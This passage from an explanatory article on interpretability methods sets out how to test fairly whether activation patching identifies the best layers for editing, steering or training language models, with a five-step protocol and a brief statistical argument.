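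*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports the results of a later competition on this benchmark. Combining methods and filtering out unstable components worked especially well for finding circuits, and nonlinear methods substantially improved the search for variables. Still, the benchmark scores these methods by further patching, so a good score doesn't show that a component is a good place to edit, steer or train.

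### Designing a fair test

A fair test has to compare the layer chosen by patching with other layers that get the same chance to work.

1. Divide the prompts into a search set, a tuning set and a test set. Keep all versions of a prompt in the same set, and reserve some formats and topics for the test set.
2. Patch every layer on the search set and choose a layer before trying any intervention. If pairs of layers are candidates, patch them jointly too.
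3. Draw control layers at random from a similar depth. Include a fixed default, the layer that works best on average across other tasks.
4. On the tuning set, give every layer the same search over strengths or training settings. Intervene on the same kind of component, with the same number of trainable weights.
5. On the test set, report the change in the target behaviour, performance on unrelated text and the size of the intervention relative to natural differences between states.

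Hase and colleagues' result is the reason to compare against a fixed default layer. Patching each fact is useful for choosing a layer only if editing the chosen layer works better than always editing the same one. Equal tuning prevents the advantage that Wang and Veitch found for heads whose steering vectors came from the same data used to select the heads. For steering, repeating the test with an equally long vector in an unrelated direction would show whether the effect is specific to the task.

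Unseen prompts should include new kinds of text. When Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to a model's training data, the model's judgments improved on newspaper and textbook passages but reversed on chat messages. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that steering can help on average yet have no effect, or do harm, on individual prompts. The test should therefore report how many answers improve and how many get worse.

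One task is too few, because with three control layers the located layer would come first a quarter of the time by chance. Over ten independent tasks, it would come first in six or more by chance only about 2% of the time, so that result would be reasonable evidence that patching helps to choose the layer.
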